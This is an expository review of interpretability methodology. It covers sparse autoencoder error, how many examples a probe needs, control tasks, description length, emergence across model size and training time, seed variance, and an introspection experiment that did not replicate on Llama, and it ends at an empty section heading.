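*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* calculates the error vector *x* − *x̂* of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations, then tries to predict it with a linear function of the original activation *x*. The reasoning is that a feature the SAE has not learned is still a direction in *x*, so a linear function should recover much of the error from missing it. Error that the SAE itself introduces, for example by giving a latent the wrong coefficient, is a more complicated function of *x*, so most of it should remain after the linear prediction.

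In the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models tested, the linearly predictable part of the SAE error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part, for a fixed number of active latents, stayed roughly constant. In other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. Larger SAEs tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A more powerful method of choosing the coefficients reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

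The evidence that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer missing features is suggestive but not conclusive. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are modest, and a clean separation would presumably have produced larger ones. The method worked well on artificial activations built from SAE latents, where the researchers knew how much error of each kind they had added, but it failed on sums of random vectors.

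A large reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a bigger dictionary would find a missing feature. The linear part of the error is a better place to look, since it shrinks as latents are added and probably holds most of the features that don't yet have a latent. If the concept can be predicted from the error on tokens where it occurs, the network represents it and the SAE missed it. Training a small probe on the error vectors takes far less compute than training a larger SAE, but the probe needs enough labelled examples.

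## How many examples a linear probe needs

A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, so probing a wider network means estimating more weights from the same labelled examples. Sampling noise affects every weight, and if there are few examples, the combined noise can hide a direction that the network contains. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the width of the activations, and much faster as the difference between the classes shrinks.

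### Why the number grows with width

Suppose activations have *d* entries, and two classes of example, such as true and false statements, differ only in their average activation. The averages lie δ noise standard deviations apart along some direction *u*, and the noise is equally strong in all *d* dimensions. The simplest probe estimates *u* by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's.

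With *n* independent examples, half in each class, each average has a noise variance of 2/*n* in every dimension. Subtracting one average from the other adds the variances, which gives 4/*n* per dimension and a total squared length of about 4*d*/*n*. The real difference has a squared length of δ². When *d* is large, nearly all of the noise is at right angles to *u*, so the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is about

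δ / √(δ² + 4*d*/*n*).

Width and sample size enter this formula only through their ratio, so it makes sense to count examples per dimension. Reaching a cosine of *c* takes *n*/*d* = 4*c*²/[(1 − *c*²)δ²]. With δ = 0.05, a cosine of 0.5 needs about 533 examples per dimension.

| Separation δ | Best possible accuracy | Examples per dimension for a cosine of 0.5 | For a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
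| 2 | 84% | 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 5 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 33 | 426 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 533 | 6,800 |

Halving the separation quadruples the number of examples needed. At 533 examples per dimension, a probe on a network of width 896 needs about 478,000 examples. The same dataset at a width of 5,120 would give a cosine of only 0.23, so moving a probe to a larger network without enlarging the dataset weakens the experiment.

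Detecting weak signals also requires large test sets. At δ = 0.05, a probe with a cosine of 0.5 classifies about 50.5% of examples correctly, and distinguishing that from chance with a power of 0.8 requires roughly 79,000 independent test examples.

The derivation is illustrative and not fitted to any study. Real activations are far noisier in some directions than in others, neighbouring tokens are not independent, and most probes use gradient descent instead of averaging.

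### A sweep from 150 to 1,000 examples per dimension

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, preprint, April 2026) reports a case in which a probe's result depended on the number of examples. The study examines whether a language model's middle layers contain information about the model's errors that its output does not reveal.

The probe's target is based on the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Much of the loss can be predicted from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its top choice. Carmichael therefore fitted a regression that predicts the loss from confidence and the length of the activation vector. The probe's label is whether the real loss was higher than the regression predicted. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, controlling for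 confidence and vector length.

When Carmichael applied these controls, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 on the smallest GPT-2 model and by an average of 60% across 14 models. Without the controls, a probe would mostly have been measuring confidence.

Carmichael treats a score of 0.15 or less as below the detection floor, because random probes, probes trained on shuffled labels and underpowered probes all score near or below that value. The standard number of examples is 350 per dimension, where an example is one token of Wikipedia text. Each reported score is the average for seven probes with different random starting weights, or seeds.

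On one model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activations have a width of 896, Carmichael tried seven budgets.

| Examples per dimension | Tokens used to train the probe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 450 | 134,000 to 403,000 | 0.145 to 0.153 |
| 600 | 538,000 | 0.215 |
| 800 | 717,000 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 896,000 | 0.248 |

Tripling the data from 150 to 450 examples per dimension barely changed the signal, but with still more data it rose clearly above the detection floor. At 150 examples per dimension, the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.005, so an experimenter who stopped there would have had a precise estimate at the floor and could easily have taken that precision to mean the experiment was adequate.

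The seeds change only the probe's starting weights, so a narrow interval across seeds does not show adequate statistical power. All seven probes learn from the same activations and labels, so they share the same sampling error. A linear probe trained in the usual way also has a single best solution for a given dataset, and different seeds should end up near it even if it is far from the true direction.

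Drawing fresh data of the same size might not reveal the problem either. In the stylised model with δ = 0.05 and *d* = 896, 150 examples per dimension give a cosine of about 0.29, with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 across independent datasets. The noise points in a different direction each time, but its length hardly changes, so every dataset gives a similarly poor probe. Resampling the documents, as Carmichael did for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, measures how much a score varies at one dataset size. Testing whether the score is still limited by data requires changing that size.

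Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.014 on GPT-2, so a score of 0.15 on Qwen 0.5B probably reflects part of the real signal. It counts as a null only because Carmichael set the floor above it, based partly on scores from underpowered probes. A score below the floor therefore can't show by itself whether the signal is absent or the probe had too little data.

### Checking whether a probe has enough data

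A common check is whether halving the training data makes the probe worse. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that language models hold internally, trained a probe to classify answers as correct or incorrect. The probe performed very similarly with 1,000 and 2,000 training questions, and the paper presents this as evidence that it was not under-trained.

This is reasonable evidence when a probe already performs well, but much weaker evidence when it finds nothing. The Qwen probe would have passed the same check at 300 examples per dimension, since its score was just as low at 150. If a probe's score stays near the floor as examples are added, there may still be too few for the signal to appear.

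The Qwen sweep also doesn't show whether the jump came from more distinct examples or more training steps. Carmichael's probes make 20 passes through their training data in batches of 4,096 tokens, so more tokens also mean more steps. That works out to about 660 steps at 150 examples per dimension, 2,000 at 450 and 2,600 at 600. The same ambiguity affected the shorter runs in Braun and colleagues' work on sparse autoencoders.

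Two observations make the number of training steps a plausible explanation. In the stylised model, a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a separation of roughly 0.5, and reaching a cosine of 0.5 at that separation should take about five examples per dimension. Qwen needed about a hundred times as many. The model also predicts that, at δ = 0.05, the cosine rises smoothly from 0.29 to 0.47 between 150 and 450 examples per dimension, but Carmichael found that it stayed flat. On GPT-2, the direction Carmichael's probe found was almost at right angles to the directions in which activations vary most, and gradient descent can be slow to learn such directions. Training the 150-example probe for four times as many passes would help distinguish the two explanations.

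### Networks that stay near 0.1

Several networks in the study scored about 0.1 at every layer: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B. A second version of Pythia 1.4B, trained on text with the duplicates removed, scored 0.100. Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal in these networks and that a lack of probe data cannot explain the low scores, because the probes had well over the number of examples at which Qwen's signal appeared.

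The paper's numbers only partly support that. The standard budget of 350 examples per dimension is below the threshold of 450 to 600 found in the one model with a sweep. Carmichael replies that the absolute number of tokens was larger, which is true for the Llama models and Pythia 1.4B but not for Pythia 410M.

| Network | Width | Examples per dimension | Tokens used to train the probe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
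| Pythia 70M | 512 | 350 | 179,000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2 124M | 768 | 350 | 269,000 | 0.288 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 600 | 538,000 | 0.215 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 350 | 358,000 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 350 | 717,000 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 350 | 717,000 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 350 | 1,075,000 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 350 | 1,434,000 | 0.093 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5,120 | 68 | 348,000 | 0.194 |

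The Qwen threshold is not a general rule. Qwen 14B scored 0.194 with only 68 examples per dimension. GPT-2 and Pythia 70M gave strong signals on the standard budget, with fewer examples than Qwen 0.5B needed, both in total and per dimension. Both models are narrower than Qwen 0.5B, so their results count against Carmichael's inference from the sweep that small models need more data per dimension than large ones. The number of examples a probe needs seems to depend on how strongly the network represents the signal, which is consistent with the stylised model.

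The best comparison is between Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B, which have the same width and were probed with the same number of examples. Pythia 1B scored 0.246 and Pythia 1.4B scored 0.106. If a lack of data explains the difference, the signal in the larger model must be fainter or harder to learn. More flexible probes didn't recover the signal, scoring 0.139 on Pythia 410M and 0.172 on Pythia 1.4B, but such probes tend to need more data.

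Carmichael also probed both models at ten points during their training, using the same method each time. Eight of those points are shown here.

| Tokens used to train the network | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 2.1 billion | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16.8 billion | 0.242 | 0.156 |
| 33.6 billion | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 67.1 billion | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 134.2 billion | 0.257 | 0.214 |
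| 268.4 billion | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 299.9 billion | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The strongest evidence against a simple shortage of data comes from the 1.4B model. Early in its training, the standard budget was enough for the probe to read a signal of 0.314, so the probe works at that width and on that architecture. The signal then faded while the model's predictions kept improving. This is the reverse of the more familiar case, in which structure forms only with more training.

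"Erased" is still a stronger word than the evidence supports. In the stylised model, detecting a signal that has shrunk to a quarter of its original strength takes about sixteen times as many examples, so a probe trained on a fixed number of examples may miss it. The 1.4B model's score also recovered to 0.214 at 134 billion tokens before falling again, so the signal's earlier disappearance was not permanent. The early signal may also be different from the late one. After half a billion tokens, both models were still very poor at predicting text, and a probe could perhaps anticipate their errors from simple properties such as how common a word is.

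A sweep over training set sizes on one of the low-scoring networks would largely settle whether the network lacks the signal or the probe had too few examples. Running Pythia 410M at 1,000 examples per dimension would take about 1.02 million tokens, slightly fewer than Carmichael used for Llama 3B. Until then, the low scores are good evidence that these networks represent the signal more weakly than their neighbours, but less convincing evidence that they lack it.

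The choice of text can matter as much as the number of tokens. Carmichael trained some probes on C4, a collection of web pages, with the same total number of tokens. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the C4 probe scored −0.029 when tested on C4, while a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on the same kind of text. The signal was therefore present, but the C4 probe missed it even though its training data seemed to match the test data better. Carmichael suggests that web text makes the labels noisier. C4 probes also failed on most of the other models tested this way, and the study did not try training on more C4 tokens.

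### Control tasks for probes that learn too much

A probe with enough examples and flexibility can produce the opposite error by learning the task itself, in which case its high accuracy reveals little about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure for parts of speech. A probe could learn that the word "walk" usually has the label "verb" without using anything the network has computed about the sentence. To measure this, the researcher assigns every distinct word a random part of speech, relabels the dataset to match, and trains the same kind of probe on this control task. Since "walk" has the same random label everywhere, the probe can learn the control task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the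 real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed the word-embedding layer of the language model ELMo with a network of two hidden layers. It scored higher on random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%).

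A control has to test for the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by the chance that they rank a successful state above a failed one. They beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

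Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and low selectivity as leaving the question open. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution about low values. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although a separate test had suggested that it was the least able to learn tasks by itself. The paper considers one explanation, that the network's activations may help with the control task because they contain the identity of each word, which is all the random labels depend on.

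For a null result, a high control score can be mildly reassuring, because it shows that the probe had enough examples and training to learn something from these activations. But word identity is usually a strong signal, so the same amount of data and training might not be enough to detect a weak one.

### Description length and loss-data curves

A probe's accuracy at one sample size doesn't measure the effort needed to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov measure this effort as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

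In their online version, the sender and receiver agree on a probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without any prediction, at log₂*K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those examples, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂*p* bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. If *t*₁ is the size of the first block, the total is

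*L* = *t*₁ log₂*K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label | activation),

where the sum covers all later labels. The code is short when the probe predicts well after only a few examples.

Measuring description length reverses the misleading accuracy result on ELMo's embedding layer. The real labels took 173 kilobits to encode and the random ones 302, even though the probe was more accurate on the random labels. The real labels had the shorter description length in all ten probe settings tested on that layer, although accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them.

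Description length still depends on how much data the researcher has. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot the probe's loss on held-out data against the number of training examples. They call this the loss-data curve, and description length is the area under it up to the size of the dataset. When curves for two layers cross, the better layer changes with the amount of data. They demonstrated this on ELMo with part-of-speech labels:

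| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Description length, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | more than 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, layer 0 has the shortest code. With the full dataset, it has by far the longest.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) had the same problem with a different kind of network. It compared a linear probe on 512 internal features with a baseline that used a single feature. In a pilot with 64 prompts, the baseline predicted whether a generated movement was balanced slightly better than the best layer did, by 0.832 to 0.814. The baseline hardly depends on the number of training prompts, but the probe improved with more of them and overtook the baseline somewhere between 52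 and 100. The pilot's test set of 12 prompts was also too small to establish which was better. The paper concludes that a lead is evidence about the model only if it persists as the data grows. The probe overtook the baseline with well under one training prompt per feature, so linear probes don't always need hundreds of examples per dimension.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the required performance in advance and measuring how much data a probe needs to reach it. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples at which the probe's expected loss is ε or below. If the loss is still above ε when the data runs out, the result is "more than *n*". With 461 examples, the result was "more than 461" for all three ELMo layers, although one layer already had the shortest description length.

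Reporting a null as "more than *n*" is useful because it includes the budget and doesn't claim that the structure is absent. But the method assumes that more data never makes the probe worse, and if ε is below what any probe could achieve, the answer will be "more than *n*" for every *n*. It is also unsafe to extrapolate from a flat curve. Whitney and colleagues construct a task in which the label depends on a hidden pattern across *d* binary inputs. A learner that solves for the pattern exactly can do little better than guess until it has about *d* independent examples, after which it is almost always right.

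Carmichael's results can be stated the same way, with 0.21 as the required score. Reaching it takes between 450 and 600 examples per dimension on Qwen 0.5B and more than 350 on Pythia 410M, if Pythia can reach that score at all.

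## Structure that appears only in larger or longer-trained models

Researchers could use a larger probing dataset to settle what Pythia 410M contains, but to learn what a bigger or longer-trained network would contain, they have to study a different model.

### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced how one kind, the induction head, forms during training. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A once, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

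Induction requires two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each token's representation. The induction head, in the later layer, uses this information to find the token B that followed the current token A the last time A appeared, and makes B more likely as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at many points in their training. They measured how much a model learns from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start. Induction heads also formed between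 about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens.

An experiment on a checkpoint at 2 billion training tokens would have found no induction heads, however much text it used. That negative result would have been correct for the checkpoint, but concluding that transformers don't learn to continue repeated patterns would have been wrong, because the same network could do so 3 billion tokens later. In large models, the window in which induction heads form covers only about 1–2% of training, so few people would stop before it by accident, but a researcher training a small model from scratch easily could. The exact window depends on the models and training settings, and its location in the large models is approximate because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each.

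One-layer models never formed induction heads at any stage of training. Olsson and colleagues tested whether this was because one layer cannot run two heads in sequence. They changed the architecture so that a single head could read each token together with the one before it. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Ordinary one-layer models therefore lack induction heads because of their architecture, and longer training would not have changed this.

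Later work has followed the process more closely in toy models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a small transformer, three of which together make up the induction head. The loss dropped as those three grew, and training only those three followed much the same course, slightly faster. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) removed the output of first-layer heads at successive checkpoints. At the end of training, accuracy was still 99.98% without that output, but earlier in training those heads had helped to reduce the loss. Testing only the finished network would have missed a mechanism it had used earlier, much as testing only the finished Pythia 1.4B would miss the signal that faded during its training.

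### Grokking

Induction heads appeared together with the behaviour they support, but in grokking the internal structure forms long before behaviour changes. A network that groks fits its training data early but does badly on new examples until much later, when test accuracy suddenly rises. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network.

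The main network had one layer and learned to add two numbers modulo 113, like hours on a clock with 113 positions. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through that data. The finished network represents each number *a* as a rotation by an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It uses trigonometric identities to combine the two rotations into one by *w*(*a* + *b*), then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. The network does this for five values of *k*, and the five waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

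Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much earlier checkpoints already relied on them. They computed a restricted loss by keeping only these frequencies in the output, so it falls as the circuit improves. They also removed the frequencies and computed the loss on the training examples. This excluded loss rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

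| Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorises and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high and flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling as the network sheds its memorised answers |

A test that measured only performance on unseen pairs would give the same null result at epoch 1,000 and epoch 9,000. At epoch 1,000, the network had no general method of addition. By epoch 9,000, the circuit for general addition had largely formed, but memorised answers still masked it.

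Nanda and colleagues could define the internal measures only after reverse-engineering the finished network, which Barez and colleagues describe as the usual procedure. Such measures can explain an early null in retrospect, but they don't help with a structure that nobody has yet found in any model. They also did not let Nanda and colleagues predict when the drop would come. Longer training is not always enough either. Networks did not grok this task without regularisation such as weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, so a null after a very long run may be due to a training setting.

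### Truth directions in three sizes of LLaMA-2

Studies of language models compare sizes more often than checkpoints. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models have a single direction that separates true statements from false ones. They took activations at the full stop ending simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most.

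In a model with 7 billion parameters, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In a 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one kind would tend to reverse the true and false labels on the other. In a 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction. A researcher who had only the 13-billion-parameter model might have concluded that language models have no general representation of truth for such statements.

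The plots can't establish that the smaller models lack the direction, because a plot of the two largest sources of variation leaves out directions that account for less variation. Layer matters as well as model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in middle layers, and aligned with it in later layers. Probing too early a layer can therefore give the same null result as probing too small a model.

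Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. They added a direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model treated false statements as confidently true. The test statements were about Spanish vocabulary, which none of the training sets below contained.

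| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Locations of cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.66 |

With data about cities, the difference of averages finds a usable truth direction in the 13-billion-parameter model, and it works better there than in the 70-billion model. Logistic regression alone would wrongly suggest that such a direction appears only somewhere between those two sizes. Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features, which can improve classification while moving the direction away from the one the model uses. For number comparisons, the 13-billion model remains well behind with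 either method, so an effect of size is more plausible there.

Correctly describing how structure depends on model size requires a method that works at each size. Marks and Tegmark studied only one model family, and they could not distinguish "true" from related properties such as "commonly believed".

### The dispute over sudden emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that many abilities appear in larger models without early signs in smaller ones. If structure grew smoothly with scale, a careful experimenter could often see its beginnings in a small model. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training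 compute, then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives an example of a null result that led researchers to suspect the wrong cause. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when it was shown one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and roughly eight times as much training compute. The change was therefore unnecessary for beating chance, though it might also have worked.

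*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, and the test counts only fully correct answers, so the expected score is *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 lifts the score from 0.01% to 0.6%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts it from 11% to 35%. On a test of 100 questions, a model with *p* = 0.6 has a 55% chance of getting no answers right, even though it gets 60% of tokens right on average.

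Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that on six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved at small model sizes while accuracy was still near chance. But they doubted that metrics fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string exactly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports that doubt. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score all stayed flat until the model's loss on its general training text fell below a threshold, and then all three improved.

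*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports the definition that follows from this result: an ability is emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Reports of null results would be more useful if they gave the model's loss as well as its parameter count, since two models of the same size may have learned very different amounts.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that some metrics create jumps, but that doesn't mean every jump will disappear under a better metric. Grokking is a small-scale counterexample, because loss on unseen pairs is continuous and still showed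 no sign of the circuit for 8,000 epochs while it formed.

### Networks of the same size that learn different things

Most studies of scale train one network at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. For one task, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

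The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. A researcher who trained one network per size would see a sudden jump at the size where the runs happened to switch from failing to succeeding, while another researcher using a different seed might see a smooth improvement. Some runs succeeded with as few as three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. One-layer networks never succeeded at any width, although they were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on.

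The split persisted when Zhao and colleagues used the highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous measure, so it was not an artefact of scoring only exact answers. They also found it in Qwen2.5 0.5B, a pretrained language model. They reset its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, training each resulting copy further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others stayed near 0% accuracy. The larger Qwen2.5 1.5B learned the format every time on the same mixture. Because the copies shared nearly all their pretrained weights, they are a weaker test than fully independent training runs, which would take far more compute.

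A negative result from a single network may mean that the structure needs a larger model, or only that this training run failed to learn it. If the structure forms in 20% of runs at a given size, a single run will lack it 80% of the time, and five independent runs will all lack it about 33% of the time.

| Independent networks, none with the structure | 95% upper bound on the share of runs that form it |
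|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

These bounds assume that the instrument would detect the structure in any network that had it. They also require new training runs of the studied model, because training seven probes from different starting weights, as in Carmichael's experiments, still tests only one network.

Continuous measures can detect progress that accuracy misses, which makes a small-scale null result more informative. When questions made up only 5% of Qwen's training mixture, most copies scored near 0%, but their losses fell into separate clusters, so some copies had made progress. If several seeds all fail and a suitable continuous measure also doesn't change as the model grows, that is much stronger evidence of absence at those sizes than one run with 0% accuracy. Predicting what happens at larger sizes is still risky. In another of Zhao and colleagues'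 tasks, average accuracy fell over some ranges of increasing size because fewer runs succeeded.

### An introspection result that did not replicate on Llama

Comparisons between models from different companies are harder to interpret than comparisons within a family, because the models differ in much more than size. An example from 2026 concerns introspection, here meaning a model's ability to report on its own internal state. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added a concept's vector to Claude models' activations and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. A response passed the strict test if it was coherent and immediately said yes and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

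An independent researcher then tried the experiment on Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the closest open model in size and type that they could run. They tested two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and in two prompt set-ups, with 20 trials of each combination. None of the 400 trials passed. In 80 control trials with no injection, the model never claimed to notice one.

By the rule of three, zero passes in 400 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the average pass rate across those 20 combinations, at one layer of one compressed copy of the model. Lindsey's 20% was for the best combination, so it is fairer to compare it with each combination separately, where zero passes in 20 trials allows a rate of up to 14%. Llama could pass 14% of trials at one combination and none at the others, and its average would be 0.7%, still within the bound. A true rate of 20%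 at any tested combination is unlikely, since it would produce 20 failures in a row only about 1% of the time.

The bound covers only the settings the researcher tried and two concepts, which are a very small sample even though both had worked on Claude. Weak injections left Llama's answers coherent but without the concept, while strong ones made it name the concept in otherwise nonsensical text. The researcher searched more finely around the strength where the answers changed from one pattern to the other, and at three other layers, but still found no passes. The researcher warned that the compression, which stores weights at lower precision, or some difference in the injection code could have caused the failure.

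Even if the null result for Llama is correct, it doesn't establish whether the difference from Opus is due to size or to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The two models had different post-training, and Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Opus. If Opus is much larger than 405 billion parameters, Llama may be too small. If Opus is about the same size or smaller, post-training becomes a more likely explanation, but differences in training data and architecture would remain possible explanations. Separating size from post-training would require varying one while holding the other fixed, for example by giving Llama-405B Anthropic's post-training.

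The researcher tentatively favoured Anthropic's post-training, combined with the scale of its largest models, as the explanation. Lindsey's comparisons lend this some support, because Claude models did not pass before post-training, and versions post-trained only to be helpful did worse than the standard ones. This suggests that post-training matters in Claude models, but not that it would be enough in a model of any size. The researcher also argued that the null result in Llama refutes the idea that introspection is a general property of large post-trained models. That is reasonable if 405 billion parameters counts as large enough, but a proponent of the idea could always set the threshold higher.

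In the comments on the write-up, a reader cited an analysis of several open models that attributed apparent introspection to changes in the uncertainty of the model's output and to clues leaking from the context, rather than to post-training. The researcher liked this account but replied that the analysis included no Anthropic model, so it could not test the claim about Anthropic's post-training. The decisive experiment would be to run the same tests on Claude, which only someone at Anthropic could do. The reader agreed that this would be needed, but found it suggestive that large open models falsely report injections about as often as Opus 4.1 does.

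### Stating what a small model cannot contain

Researchers can prevent some of these misreadings by saying in advance which structures their model is too small to have. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) do this in *Sparse Transformer* for a model they built as a testbed for interpretability methods. It has five layers and activations of width 256, and was trained on about 4.9 billion tokens of simple children's stories. Only the eight most active neurons in each layer's block of 8,192 can contribute at any token, which pushes each neuron to specialise. In an automated description test like the one in SAEBench, predictions of when a neuron is active were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss.

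Korznikov and colleagues write that the neurons specialise in surface syntax, the states of characters and simple narrative conventions. They name abstract reasoning, world knowledge and long-range dependencies as features beyond the model's scale. Failing to find a feature that encodes world knowledge in this model is therefore no evidence about larger models. The list is a judgement about capacity, which the paper does not test feature by feature, but readers can use it to decide which null results to discount.

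They also released 35 versions of the model, covering seven widths and five levels of sparsity, with checkpoints at every 10% of training. A researcher can use these to check whether a missing feature forms later in training or in a wider network. But all 35 share one random seed and one data order, so a researcher can't tell from them how often a structure would form if the same network were trained again.

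Within its limits, the model is useful because its neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer, with as many latents as the layer has neurons and the same number active per token. The closest latent to each neuron's true output direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Since the neurons were certainly present and the autoencoder had the right number of latents, its poor match can't be explained by the studied model being too small.

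## Testing whether the instrument could have found the structure

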